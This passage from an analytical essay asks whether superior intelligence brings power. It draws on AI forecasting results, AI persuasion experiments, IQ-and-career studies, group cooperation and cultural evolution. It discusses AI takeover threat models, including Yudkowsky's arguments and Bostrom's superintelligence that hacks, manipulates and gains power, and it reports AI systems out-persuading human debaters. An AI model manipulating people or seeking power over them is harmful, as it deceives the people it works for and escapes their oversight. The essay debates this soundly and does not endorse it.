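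Barak and Edelman expect intelligence to bring diminishing returns as plans extend further into the future. Elaborate weather models easily beat simple ones a few days ahead, but their advantage shrinks at longer ranges until no model does better than a rule of thumb. Barak and Edelman expect the same pattern for companies, because a company's future depends on many people who are themselves hard to predict.

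Long-term strategy is also hard to learn by trial and error. Suppose a program receives a reward only at the end of a 100-step plan, and each step has a 5% chance of leading to a dead end. Only 0.6% of its attempts will reach the end (0.95^100), so it receives almost no useful feedback. AlphaZero could return to an earlier position and try a different move, but a company's managers can't go back ten years and try a different strategy.

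Barak and Edelman imagine two competing firms. One has a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers, and the other is run entirely by AI. Both have excellent engineering, so the second firm's only advantage is in strategy, where Barak and Edelman think superior intelligence counts least. They also doubt that a board of directors would trust an AI chief executive with a plan it couldn't explain. The only justification for a chess engine's queen sacrifice may be an enormous tree of variations, and directors who accepted a business plan justified in the same way would have to follow it for years without understanding it.

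Barak and Edelman's evidence includes army test scores for Swedish men. Doctors averaged 1.2 standard deviations above the mean, heads of companies with at least 250 employees 0.85, and members of parliament about 0.7. Yet the company heads earned three times as much as the doctors. Barak and Edelman argue that if processing information were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1% on such tests.

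The same figures can support the opposite conclusion. The heads of companies with 10 to 24 employees averaged only 0.4, and the heads of companies with 25 to 249 averaged 0.6, so scores rise with company size even though running a larger company presumably involves more people and longer plans. The data also can't show how well a chief executive with abilities far outside the human range would do.

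Readers of the essay raised two further objections. One was that an AI needs to find only one long-term strategy that gives it a large advantage, so Barak and Edelman would have to explain why none exists. The other was that scientists and engineers make long-term plans too. For example, Richard Hamilton worked out a programme for proving the Poincaré conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, but its value wasn't obvious until Grigori Perelman turned it into a proof.

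A firm can also outgrow its rival over ten years without predicting that far ahead. If it does its ordinary work well enough to gain 2% on its rival every quarter, it will have grown by a factor of 2.2 relative to its rival after 40 quarters (1.02^40). Barak and Edelman could reply that the rival has the same AI engineers and should grow just as fast. That depends on whether the human in charge helps or hinders the AI engineers. Across the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues combined, human-AI teams did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better than the human, though those experiments tested individual tasks rather than years of management.

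Skill can also extend how far ahead people can predict. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* describes a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues of superforecasters, the people with the best forecasting records. Superforecasters could tell which events would happen 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead. There may still be a point beyond which nobody can predict such events, but it is clearly further out than ordinary forecasters could reach.

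### Have AI systems overtaken human forecasters?

When Narayanan and Kapoor made their prediction, AI was well behind the best human forecasters. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Human Superforecasters* (Lu, 2025) tested language models on 464 questions from the forecasting website Metaculus. The best models appeared to beat the site's crowd but did significantly worse than superforecasters.

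Metaculus also compares a team of professional forecasters with a team that combines the forecasts of the best bots. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the bot team's scores, where zero would mean that the two teams did equally well:

| Period | Bot team's score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
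| April–June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The professionals' lead has almost disappeared. If the two teams were equally good, luck alone would produce a gap at least as large as the latest one about 94% of the time. Still, four of the ten professionals finished above every bot.

An AI also won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal public forecasting tournament, for the first time on 5 September 2026, and other AIs came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants. Humans had taken the top two places in the spring. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that in July, forecasters on Metaculus gave a bot only a 15% chance of winning the Cup that ended in September.

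A single Cup is weak evidence of skill because it has only about fifty questions and luck has a large effect. Only two of the humans in the spring top ten were in the top ten partway through the summer. The ranking also seems to reward answering many questions. *AI forecasting in 2026* notes that one bot came 33rd out of 1,130 in the spring Cup, but was also 33rd among the 54 entrants who had answered more than three-quarters of the questions. A bot can easily answer every question, which most people don't have time to do.

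One of the developers behind Preseen, an AI forecasting company, used AI to turn $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi. When Astral Codex Ten asked if he could repeat this, he said no, because his AI had already taken the easy money and other people were now competing with similar systems. His profits may have come as much from the AI's speed as from its judgement. An AI can search hundreds of markets every week for mistaken prices, whereas a person might need hours to find and research one.

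The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that the accuracy of several AI systems was statistically indistinguishable from that of superforecasters. But ForecastBench, the institute's test, last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and uses a statistical adjustment to compare them with newer AI forecasts. The institute acknowledges that this comparison becomes less reliable with time. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' services and so has an interest in the result, objects in *Not So Fast* that those superforecasters worked largely alone, although teams do better than individuals, and rarely updated their forecasts.

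Robert de Neufville, who works with Preseen, wrote in 2025 that the best AI models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he says that they are now close.

*AI is not normal technology*, a critical response to Narayanan and Kapoor, describes their predictions about forecasting and persuasion as falsified or soon to be falsified. That goes too far for forecasting. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly in teams, and by December 2026 the bots had roughly matched a trained team. If human forecasters are near the limit of accuracy, the bots should stop improving at about this level. If the bots pull well ahead over the next year or two, as the recent trend suggests they might, the prediction will have failed.

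### Have they overtaken human persuaders?

The evidence on persuasion is stronger. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with nearly 19,000 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system without knowing which, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

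The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the topics and spent about eight paid hours researching them, and the top prize was £1,000. Forty-three of the debaters returned for coaching, where they could practise against the AI, see how much each of their earlier conversations had changed someone's opinion, and read what the AI would have written at any point.

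| Human persuaders | Change in opinion compared with control (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

None of the 275 people in the first two experiments had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average. Among participants who had opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to humans, depending on the group of humans.

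The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it could write. It sent an average of 294 words in less than a second, while the debaters took 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Across the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did, so the AI may have won by supplying more arguments rather than better ones.

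Narayanan and Kapoor named speed as a notable human weakness but thought it irrelevant to most tasks. In these conversations, speed apparently decided the result. They were also wrong if they thought trained people were near the limit of persuasion in general, because the AI changed opinions substantially more than the best human group did.

Narayanan and Kapoor predicted only that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially those with simple automated tools, at persuading others to act against their own self-interest. Changing one's mind about a policy in a survey requires no such sacrifice. Hackenburg and colleagues also disabled copying and pasting to keep AI-generated text out of the human messages, so debaters could not paste in prepared paragraphs, which might have closed some of the gap.

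The fourth experiment involved real money. Participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised over £800,000 for the charity. The canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence compared with the control group, and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence. Narayanan and Kapoor had already discounted such tests in their essay because people often give to charity voluntarily. That is reasonable, since persuading someone to give away a few pennies is very different from persuading them to hand over their savings. But discounting these tests makes their prediction hard to test, because an ethics committee is unlikely to approve an experiment that seriously harms participants.

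Barak and Edelman's doubts about manipulation also concern self-interest. They point out that superior intelligence doesn't help much in talking a child out of a toy. These experiments don't show that an AI would do better.

The effects also faded. Five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4. The effect on donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months. An AI might keep people persuaded by talking to them repeatedly, but the experiments didn't test this. The human persuaders were also strangers to the people they spoke to. A friend or a family doctor might do much better against the AI, because their audience already trusts them.

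### Moves that nobody has thought of

Yudkowsky and Soares would not expect anyone to list in advance the ways greater intelligence could help. A club player about to lose to Carlsen can't say which move will beat them, because if they could, they would prevent it. The same problem affects anyone who considers an AI's possible strategies and concludes that none would work, as Hoel does in his imagined game of conquering the world. If the weaker player can't find a winning move for the stronger one, that is weak evidence that none exists.

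Outside chess, the stronger player may also understand rules that the weaker one doesn't know exist. In Yudkowsky's example, a thirteenth-century engineer could study the complete design of an air conditioner and still not see why the air comes out cold, because the machine depends on facts about compressing and expanding gases that nobody had discovered. That engineer would have been wrong to see summer heat as an intrinsic limit on comfort. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that people needed centuries of experiments to learn those facts, and that an AI would need experiments too. The disagreement is then about how much an AI could infer from data that people already have.

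On this view, people may also be beginners at most of life. They had played Go for more than two thousand years, under fixed rules and with a clear result after every game, yet engines still surpassed the best professionals by a wide margin. A government that faces a pandemic has little practice and waits months to see the effects of its decisions. It would be surprising if people came closer to perfect play under these conditions than in Go. Barak and Edelman's point about training still applies, since the lack of practice would also hold back a machine that learned by trial and error, though it would matter less for one that could draw sound conclusions from a few cases.

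Yudkowsky compares facing a much more intelligent agent with facing the price of a widely traded share. The price often turns out to have been wrong, but an ordinary investor can't tell in advance whether it is too high or too low. A superhuman AI's plans might similarly fail sometimes, but a person who thought they had found a better plan would usually have overlooked something, as chess players usually have when they think Stockfish has blundered. The pinball calculation doesn't refute this argument, because the AI doesn't need to predict everything, only to predict and plan better than its opponents. But the comparison can be taken too far. KataGo's play also looked faultless to most people until another program found a way to capture its rings.

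Share prices are an unusual example of superior intelligence because no single mind produces them. One trader hears that a mine has flooded and sells, another learns of a large new customer and buys, and the price comes to reflect both facts even if neither trader knows both. The traders also depend on an exchange with common rules and on courts that enforce their contracts. The market supports Yudkowsky's claim that something can be too good for an ordinary person to outguess, but it is that good because it combines what many people know.

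AI forecasters use this collective knowledge too. Good Judgment notes that when the Forecasting Research Institute showed market prices to GPT-4.5, an earlier model, the model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. In a Financial Times test on US interest-rate decisions, an AI system did about as well as the market. But at least part of its accuracy came from the traders it was competing with, since its explanation for one forecast described relying heavily on market-based trackers.

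## Among humans, does success go to the cleverest or to those who cooperate best?

Most careers, like trading in a market, depend on what other people know and are willing to do. Patel (2026), in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, argues that power in particular comes from having the authority and trust to get large numbers of people to work with you. On this view, Donald Trump is powerful because hundreds of millions of people accept the government he leads as legitimate, not because he plans better than everyone else. Physicists are very good at abstract reasoning, but they don't run the world. Patel suspects that extreme power has less to do with abstract reasoning than with height. He thinks games such as Go and Diplomacy mislead people about where power comes from, because they isolate strategic reasoning and reward it.

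Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made a similar claim on social media. He wrote that the smartest humans don't dominate the others and aren't the ones who most want to. He thinks some people have a drive to dominate because humans evolved in hierarchical groups, whereas orangutans, which are clever but not social, lack it. A politician's staff may be smarter than the politician, yet most of them don't want the politician's job. LeCun expects people to design AI systems that behave like such staff.

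Some subordinates want the top job. Stalin rose from the post of general secretary, which many of his colleagues regarded as dull administrative work. Studies of careers can show how often the cleverest people succeed, but not what an AI system would want.

### Test scores and careers

Psychologists have compared people's scores on intelligence tests with their later careers since the early twentieth century. Strenze (2015), in *Intelligence and socioeconomic success*, combined studies that tested people when they were young and recorded their success years later. In the best of these studies, participants were under 19 on average when they took the test and over 29 when researchers recorded their education, occupation or income. The table includes some of the averages Strenze collected from other researchers for other kinds of success.

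| Kind of success | Correlation with test score |
|---|---|
| Education | 0.56 |
| Job performance, as rated by a supervisor | 0.53 |
| Status of occupation | 0.45 |
| Productivity of a group that the person leads | 0.33 |
| Becoming the leader of a group | 0.25 |
| Income | 0.23 |
| Popularity within a group | 0.10 |
| Success in negotiation | 0.07 |

Intelligence has a modest correlation with income, of 0.23. Someone who scores one standard deviation above average on an intelligence test, higher than 84% of people, can expect an income higher than that of about 59% of people. Education predicts income slightly better, with a correlation of 0.29, while parents' income (0.20), extroversion (0.10) and conscientiousness (0.07) predict it less well.

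The last two rows fit Patel's view. High scorers are barely more popular than other people or better at negotiating, though the figure for negotiation comes from only five studies with 862 participants. But high scorers are more likely to become leaders, and the groups they lead tend to get more done.

Test scores could predict success without intelligence causing it. Prosperous parents may help their children do well both on tests and at work, or schools and employers may use test scores to decide whom to admit or hire. According to Strenze, most studies find that test scores still predict success after researchers allow for parents' education, occupation and income. Family background also predicts success after they allow for test scores, so both probably matter. In a stricter comparison, Dal Bó and colleagues found that Swedish politicians had scored higher than their own siblings (*Who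 Becomes a Politician?*, 2017).

The tests also leave out part of what intelligence means here. They measure reasoning with words, numbers and shapes, but not the ability to persuade strangers or to judge whom to trust. So even if power correlates only weakly with test scores, it could correlate more strongly with intelligence in this broader sense.

### Top earners

Patel's claim is about people at the very top, and a population-wide average might hide what happens there. Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol (2023), in *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners*, studied 59,000 Swedish men who had taken a compulsory test for military service. Higher earners had generally scored better, but only up to about €60,000 a year. Above that, the average score stayed at around one standard deviation above the mean, and the top 1% of earners scored slightly lower than those just below them.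 Linköping University (2023) adds that differences in prestige between jobs such as accountant, doctor, judge and member of parliament were unrelated to ability.

In neighbouring Finland and Norway, the relationship between test results and earnings grew steeper towards the top instead of reaching the same plateau. Terviö (2023), in *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation*, used similar records from Finland. Men at the 80th percentile of earnings had an average test result at about the 60th percentile. At the 90th, it was the 68th, and in the top 1% it was the 80th. Bratsberg, Rogeberg and Terviö found the same pattern in Norway, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *IQ matters more at the very top* (2024). They had data on more than 350,000 men in each country and found almost no top earners with very low scores.

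Nobody has explained the difference. Terviö suggests that Sweden and Finland may separate earnings from investment income differently, which would matter most for the rich. He also suggests that some future top earners in Sweden may not have taken the test seriously. He says he can't think of an economic reason why ability should stop mattering in one country and not the other. All these data cover only men, and the University of Amsterdam (2023) points out that the Swedish study measured no other kinds of ability.

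Even if the Swedish plateau is real, it doesn't show that intelligence stops raising income above €60,000. In a hypothetical town of 1,000 people, half score high on a test and earn €60,000, and half score low and earn €30,000. One person in every hundred, regardless of score, also founds a company that makes them €500,000. The ten richest people are then five high scorers and five low scorers, while the next 495 are all high scorers. Average ability falls at the very top because luck decides who gets there, but a high score still doubles a person's ordinary income.

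If Patel is right, we should expect this kind of luck, and it can come from the industry someone works in as well as the company. In *Since You’re So Rich, You Must*, Böhm found no evidence that people working in finance had become more talented while their pay soared. They were apparently paid more because they worked in finance.

### Chief executives

A chief executive's power depends on other people accepting the authority of the office. In *Are CEOs born leaders?*, Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer studied 1.3 million Swedish men who had taken the army's tests at 18, and compared the 26,000 who became chief executives with the rest. Each man took a reasoning test and was interviewed by a psychologist, who looked for persistence, emotional stability, an outgoing character and a willingness to take responsibility. The researchers called the interview score noncognitive ability.

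The median chief executive of a large company was in the top 17% for cognitive ability, and in the top 5% on a combined measure of cognitive ability, noncognitive ability and height. Noncognitive ability was the best predictor of who became a chief executive, followed by cognitive ability and then height. Patel's guess about height is therefore wrong for chief executives, though it could still be right for heads of state.

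About 17% of the large-company heads were in the top 4% of men for cognitive ability. But for every large-company head, more than a hundred other managers had a better combination of traits than the median head and did not get such a job during the seven years of the study. Adams and colleagues conclude that the traits appear necessary but not sufficient for getting one. The three traits explained only about a tenth of the extra pay that heads of large companies received.

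Founders scored 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations lower than the heads of non-family companies, and members of a founding family who had taken over the firm scored lower still. An heir doesn't have to persuade a board that they are the best candidate. LeCun suggests that some of the cleverest people may also not want to be in charge. According to Science Norway, Knüpfer and his colleagues think many of them find the pay too low for the pressure and uncertainty.

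None of this shows that *being* cooperative leads to the top. Patel's argument is about getting other people to cooperate with you, and a chief executive whom employees obey may be very uncooperative. In *Do Nice Guys—and Gals—Really Finish Last?* (2012), Judge, Livingston and Hurst found that American men who were less agreeable than average earned about 18% more than agreeable ones.

### How selection hides the effect of ability

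Among chief executives, ability was only weakly related to pay and company size. This does not show that ability matters little in the job, because the comparison leaves out nearly everyone who lacked the ability to be considered.

Suppose ability correlates with success at 0.5 in the whole population, and a firm hires only people from the top 10% for ability. Its employees differ much less in ability than people in general do, with a standard deviation of 0.41 instead of 1. The correlation within the firm is then

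0.5 × 0.41 / √(1 − 0.5² + 0.5² × 0.41²) ≈ 0.23

An extra point of ability still adds the same amount to success. The correlation has halved only because ability now varies less, while luck and everything else vary as much as before. For this reason, Strenze left out studies of students, single firms and single occupations, as well as a famous study that followed only children with IQs above 135.

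Employers can also distort the evidence by letting strength in one quality make up for weakness in another. If a firm hires anyone whose marks for reasoning and charm add up to at least 15 out of 20, a candidate with 10 for reasoning needs only 5 for charm, while a candidate with 6 needs 9. Among the people hired, the cleverer ones will tend to be less charming, even if the two qualities are unrelated among the applicants.

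Heads of government have passed through many rounds of selection. Someone with an IQ of 70 is very unlikely to become president, and those who do become president probably differ from each other more in luck, ambition and timing than in reasoning. LeCun is right that the smartest people don't usually rule, but the people they compete with have broadly similar ability.

### Do cleverer groups cooperate more?

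Intelligence might also bring success by making groups better at cooperating, which would partly benefit people other than the cleverest. *Intelligence, Personality, and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos, 2019) tested this with the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains from cheating but both do better if neither cheats than if both do. Participants first took a test of reasoning about abstract patterns. The researchers then put higher and lower scorers in separate sessions, without telling them why.

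In each round, the two players received 48 points each if both cooperated and 25 each if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 50 and the cooperator 12. After every round there was a three-in-four chance of another, and when a match ended the players moved on to new partners.

Higher-scoring and lower-scoring groups began by cooperating at similar rates. Cooperation then rose until it was almost universal in the higher-scoring groups, and declined in the lower-scoring ones. An early version of the study, *Higher Intelligence Groups Have Higher Cooperation Rates in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), traced the gap to small but persistent differences in how players responded when their partner had cooperated. Higher scorers nearly always cooperated in return, while lower scorers defected more often.

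Defecting on a cooperative partner was a poor choice. The player gained 2 points at once but, if the partner then defected for the rest of the match, lost 23 points in every later round. With a three-in-four chance of continuing after each round, a match lasted three more rounds on average, so the loss would average 69 points.

Small lapses of this kind can have large effects because a single one can start a cycle of retaliation. If each player lapses in 2% of rounds, a pair has an 85% chance of completing a four-round match without a lapse (0.98⁸), but if each lapses in 10% of rounds, the chance is only 43% (0.9⁸). People who repeatedly meet partners who defect learn to defect first.

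In this game, understanding the long-run consequences did more to sustain cooperation than a friendly disposition. When Proto and colleagues lowered the chance of another round, which made cooperation less valuable, higher-scoring and lower-scoring groups behaved alike, so the higher scorers were not simply nicer. When the researchers sorted people by personality, agreeable and conscientious people cooperated more at first, but the difference faded with experience.

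In *Intelligence, Errors, and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (2022), the same three researchers also found that lower scorers did better in mixed groups than among themselves, while higher scorers did somewhat worse. Average cooperation and earnings were higher in mixed groups. Some of the benefit of a person's intelligence therefore went to the people they played with.

But intelligence can also reduce trust. In *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues told players one another's intelligence scores, and cooperation fell because higher scorers trusted lower-scoring partners less. A clever player who expects a partner to make mistakes may refuse to cooperate even when both could have kept to the deal. In a game where two players want to coordinate but prefer different outcomes, higher scorers tried to force their preferred outcome,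 at least when the difference in rewards was small.

### Collective intelligence

In *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups* (2010), Anita Woolley and colleagues had 699 people work in groups of two to five on tasks including puzzles, brainstorming and dividing up limited resources. Groups that did well at one task tended to do well at the others. In the first of two studies, a single factor accounted for 43% of the variation in performance, much as general intelligence does for individuals. A group's score on this factor also predicted how well it later played checkers against a computer.

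A group's collective intelligence was only weakly related to its members' average intelligence-test score (a correlation of 0.15) or to its cleverest member's score (0.19). Groups did better when members scored well on a test of reading emotions from photographs of people's eyes, and when they shared speaking turns more equally. Groups with more women also did better, which the researchers attributed mostly to women's higher scores on the emotion-reading test.

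These results, often cited as evidence that cooperation matters more than intelligence, come from two studies with only 192 groups between them, so a measured correlation of 0.15 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.01 to 0.29. Averaging the members' ability also makes its effect harder to detect. Random groups of three differ in average ability only 58% as much as individuals do (1/√3), because clever and less clever members partly cancel out. The same restriction of range weakens correlations among chief executives.

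Other researchers had trouble reproducing the results. In *Smart Groups of Smart People* (2017), Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta reported three studies with 312 people. Individual intelligence accounted for about 80% of the differences between groups, while equal turn-taking and the number of women made no detectable difference. Barlow and Dennis (2016), in *Not as Smart as We Think*, found no general factor in groups that worked together by text chat. In *The Structure of Group Task Performance* (2017), Credé and Howardson reanalysed earlier data and argued that performance on different tasks was too weakly related to support a general factor.

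*Quantifying Collective Intelligence in Human Groups* (2021), a reply by Riedl, Woolley and colleagues, used much more data, from 1,356 groups in 22 samples, and again found a general factor. The way members worked together predicted this factor better than their individual skill did, though skill mattered too. The evidence for some general factor is therefore better than it was in 2017, but the original suggestion that members' intelligence hardly matters looks wrong.

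### Nations

Patel uses the economist Garett Jones's work to argue that intelligence matters more for societies than for individuals. Richard Trevithick invented a high-pressure steam engine and died poor, but Britain had many people like him and built a global empire. In *National IQ and National Productivity* (2011), Jones writes that a 30-point difference in IQ between two people predicts wages about 30% higher, while the same difference between two countries' averages predicts average incomes about eight times as high.

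Jones proposes that populations with higher test scores save more, support better economic policies and can run complicated production in which one mistake ruins the product. He also thinks they cooperate more. In *Are Smarter Groups More Cooperative?* (2008), he combined 36 prisoner's dilemma experiments at American colleges and found that students cooperated 5 to 8% more often for every 100-point increase in their college's average score on the SAT, an admissions test. The colleges surely differed in other ways, but Proto and colleagues later found a similar effect in a controlled experiment.

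The national data are much weaker. Many studies of national IQ rely on figures that Richard Lynn and Tatu Vanhanen compiled. Their first collection had test results for only 81 of 185 countries, and they estimated the rest mainly from neighbouring countries. Some of the results came from small or unrepresentative samples. *A Systematic Literature Review of the Average IQ of Sub-Saharan Africans* (Wicherts, Dolan and van der Maas, 2010) put that average at about 80 by British standards, whereas Lynn and Vanhanen had put it below 70. Even scores from a well-chosen sample may not be comparable with those from other countries if the people tested have little experience of such tests.

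International school tests avoid some of these problems, and they also tend to show higher scores in richer countries. But wealth can raise scores by paying for better schools, food and health care. Dutch conscripts' results rose by about 20 IQ points between 1952 and 1982, far too fast for genetic change to be the cause. A national average must therefore partly reflect a country's development, which is what Jones wants it to explain.

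North and South Koreans shared a language, a culture and a long history until 1945, but South Koreans are now many times richer. A difference in average ability can't have caused this gap in wealth, although decades of malnutrition in the North may since have created such a difference. In this case, the rules under which people cooperate were evidently decisive.

Migration shows the same thing on a smaller scale. In *The Place Premium* (2008), Clemens, Montenegro and Pritchett estimated that workers from many poor countries earn several times as much in the United States as similar workers do at home. Moving changes everything around them, including machinery, laws and colleagues, but doesn't multiply their abilities. Jones can attribute part of the gain to the colleagues' intelligence, but the comparison can't separate that effect from those of the laws and machinery.

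### Children and apes

The differences between people are small compared with the differences between species. People who fear superhuman AI often cite humans' control over the fate of chimpanzees as a warning. But humans also learn from one another far more than chimpanzees do, so the comparison alone doesn't show whether intelligence or social learning gave humans that control.

For *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (2007), Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave the same tests to 105 children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. Some tests were about the physical world, such as tracking a hidden reward, comparing quantities or choosing a tool. Children and chimpanzees both got about 68% of these right, and orangutans 59%. Other tests were social, such as copying a solution, following someone's gaze or understanding a gesture. Children got about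 74% of these right, and the apes 33 to 36%.

If young children reason about objects no better than chimpanzees but learn from others much better, social learning looks like the distinctive human advantage. However, the experimenters were all human, so the apes had to read the gestures of another species, while the children had some language and more than two years of family life behind them. The result also covers only toddlers. Adult humans understand physical causes far better than adult chimpanzees, perhaps because their brains keep developing or because they have learned more from other people.

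*Identification of the Social and Cognitive Processes Underlying Human Cumulative Culture* (2012), by Lewis Dean and colleagues, describes an experiment that tested whether groups could build on their members' discoveries. The groups were given a puzzle box with three stages, each of which could be solved only after the one before and gave a better reward. After 30 hours, only one of 33 chimpanzees had reached the final stage. In five of eight groups of nursery-school children, at least two children had reached it within two and a half hours. The successful children showed one another what to do, copied one another and shared their rewards, while the chimpanzees did hardly any of this.

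### How group size affects technology

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) that humans owe their dominance more to this shared, accumulating culture than to individual brainpower. His examples include European explorers who starved in places where local people lived well. In 1861, Robert Burke and William Wills died in the Australian interior after eating nardoo, a plant that local people ate but that needs careful preparation. Their companion John King survived because the Yandruwandha people took him in. The explorers were as intelligent as anyone else, but they lacked knowledge that had taken many generations to accumulate.

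Henrich had earlier proposed a simple model of how such knowledge grows or disappears. In each generation, *N* people try to copy the most skilled person. Most copies are worse than the original, typically by an amount α, but they vary with a spread β, so an occasional copy is better. The skill of the best person then changes in each generation by

β(ln N + 0.577) − α

More learners mean more chances of a lucky improvement. Skill grows only if the number of learners, *N*, is greater than e^(α/β − 0.577), and otherwise it declines. The table gives the required population for a few illustrative values.

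| Typical copying loss relative to spread (α/β) | Population needed for skill to grow |
|---|---|
| 5 | 83 |
| 6 | 227 |
| 10 | about 12,400 |
| 15 | about 1.8 million |

Maxime Derex and colleagues found a similar effect in *Experimental Evidence for the Influence of Group Size on Cultural Complexity* (2013). People played a computer game in groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16, making either a simple arrowhead or a more complicated fishing net. They saw a demonstration at the start and could later learn from one another. Larger groups lost less of what they had been shown, improved on it more often and were more likely to keep both skills.

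Even in these games, a group's success depends on more than its size. Derex and Robert Boyd found in *Partial Connectivity Increases Cultural Accumulation within Groups* (2016) that groups in which everyone could see everyone else's work soon converged on the same solution. Groups of the same size with fewer connections kept several approaches going and combined them into solutions that the fully connected groups never found. Outside the laboratory, Kline and Boyd found in *Population Size Predicts Technological Complexity in Oceania* (2010) that larger island populations had more kinds of fishing tools. But they compared only ten societies, and other anthropologists dispute that population size explains much of the archaeological record.

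### Brains or culture?

Yudkowsky argues that humans could accumulate science and engineering because their brains were better. Chimpanzees also live in groups and learn from one another, but they have accumulated nothing similar. The change in the brain need not have been large by evolutionary standards. Human and chimpanzee brains have much the same basic design, although the human brain is about three times as big.

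This argument fits Henrich's own model. Better brains might copy more accurately, which lowers α, or produce more good ideas, which raises β. If chimpanzees had the table's α/β ratio of 15, they would need a population of 1.8 million to make any progress, and far fewer exist. A species with a ratio of 5 would need only 83. Doubling the population has the same effect as reducing α, the typical copying loss, by 0.69β, so a larger population can make up for less capable brains, and vice versa. Nobody has measured these values for chimpanzees or early humans.

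Giving an ape a human upbringing is one way to separate the two explanations. The bonobo Kanzi grew up among researchers, learned to use hundreds of symbols and responded correctly to most of several hundred spoken requests, about as well as a two-year-old child. No wild bonobo has done nearly as much, so culture can raise an ape's performance. But Kanzi did not continue to develop as a human child would, which suggests that his brain limited how far he could progress.

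Burke and Wills are the opposite case, because they had human brains but lacked the relevant culture. Their deaths show that intelligence couldn't replace local knowledge quickly enough to save two hungry men. A few hundred equally intelligent people with a century to experiment might have succeeded, since some group must have worked out how to prepare nardoo for the first time.

They need not have understood why the preparation worked. In *Causal Understanding Is Not Necessary for the Improvement of Culturally Evolving Technology* (2019), Derex and colleagues had people adjust weights on a wheel to make it roll down a track faster. Each person had five attempts and could see the previous person's last two settings. The wheels got faster along each chain of five people, but the later participants understood the physics no better than the first. This supports Henrich's view that a group can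 produce better designs than any member could explain. But every participant was a human adult who could read the results and choose sensible changes, so the experiment doesn't show how much of that ability a chimpanzee would need.

The timing of human evolution doesn't settle the matter either. Brains had reached about their present size hundreds of thousands of years before farming began some 12,000 years ago, so the growth in human power since then can't be due to larger brains. It can be due to culture and larger populations, as Henrich would expect. But brain size had roughly tripled over the previous few million years, and Henrich thinks culture helped to drive that too, since tools and cooking made it possible to feed a large brain and useful knowledge made one worth having. If larger brains and culture each promoted the other, it may be impossible to separate their contributions to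 human dominance.

Neanderthals had brains as large as ours but apparently lived in smaller and more isolated groups. Their disappearance fits Henrich's account, though their brains may also have differed in ways that skulls don't reveal. Repeating Derex's experiments with groups that differ independently in size and in their members' test scores could provide better evidence. If doubling a group's size helped more than adding clever members, that would favour Henrich's account of differences between human societies. But the experiments would not measure the difference between humans and chimpanzees, because no two groups of human participants differ that much.

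## Would an AI advantage come from one superior mind or from many working together?

Researchers can vary the size of a human group and the ability of its members separately, but the two are harder to separate with software because one excellent model is also a potential workforce. A company that wants a second brilliant engineer has to find her, persuade her to join and wait while she learns the job. If a language model can do the job, the company can immediately start as many copies as the available computers can run, each with everything the model learned in training.

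Copying an AI model helps with some kinds of cooperation more than others. Copies can pool their judgement quickly, since each can send the others a long report in seconds. Copies with the same aims should also find it easier to trust each other, but a copy's aims depend partly on its instructions. Two copies that run rival shops for different owners have conflicting instructions, which puts them back in a prisoner's dilemma. Copying a model also doesn't give it any authority it lacks, such as the power to sign contracts.

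Copying also makes it harder to distinguish one mind from many working together. A program might start nine copies of itself, read their answers and return the best one. A customer who sees only that answer would credit one intelligent system, while an engineer who sees the messages would call it a team. The distinction still affects forecasts, because a rival could match a larger team by buying more computers but could match a superior mind only by building a better model.

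### How many copies would be enough?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* gives the best-known account of a single system that outthinks everyone. His imagined system has "cognitive superpowers". It can design better AI, break into software, manipulate people, grow rich, develop advanced weapons and make plans that no human would have thought of.

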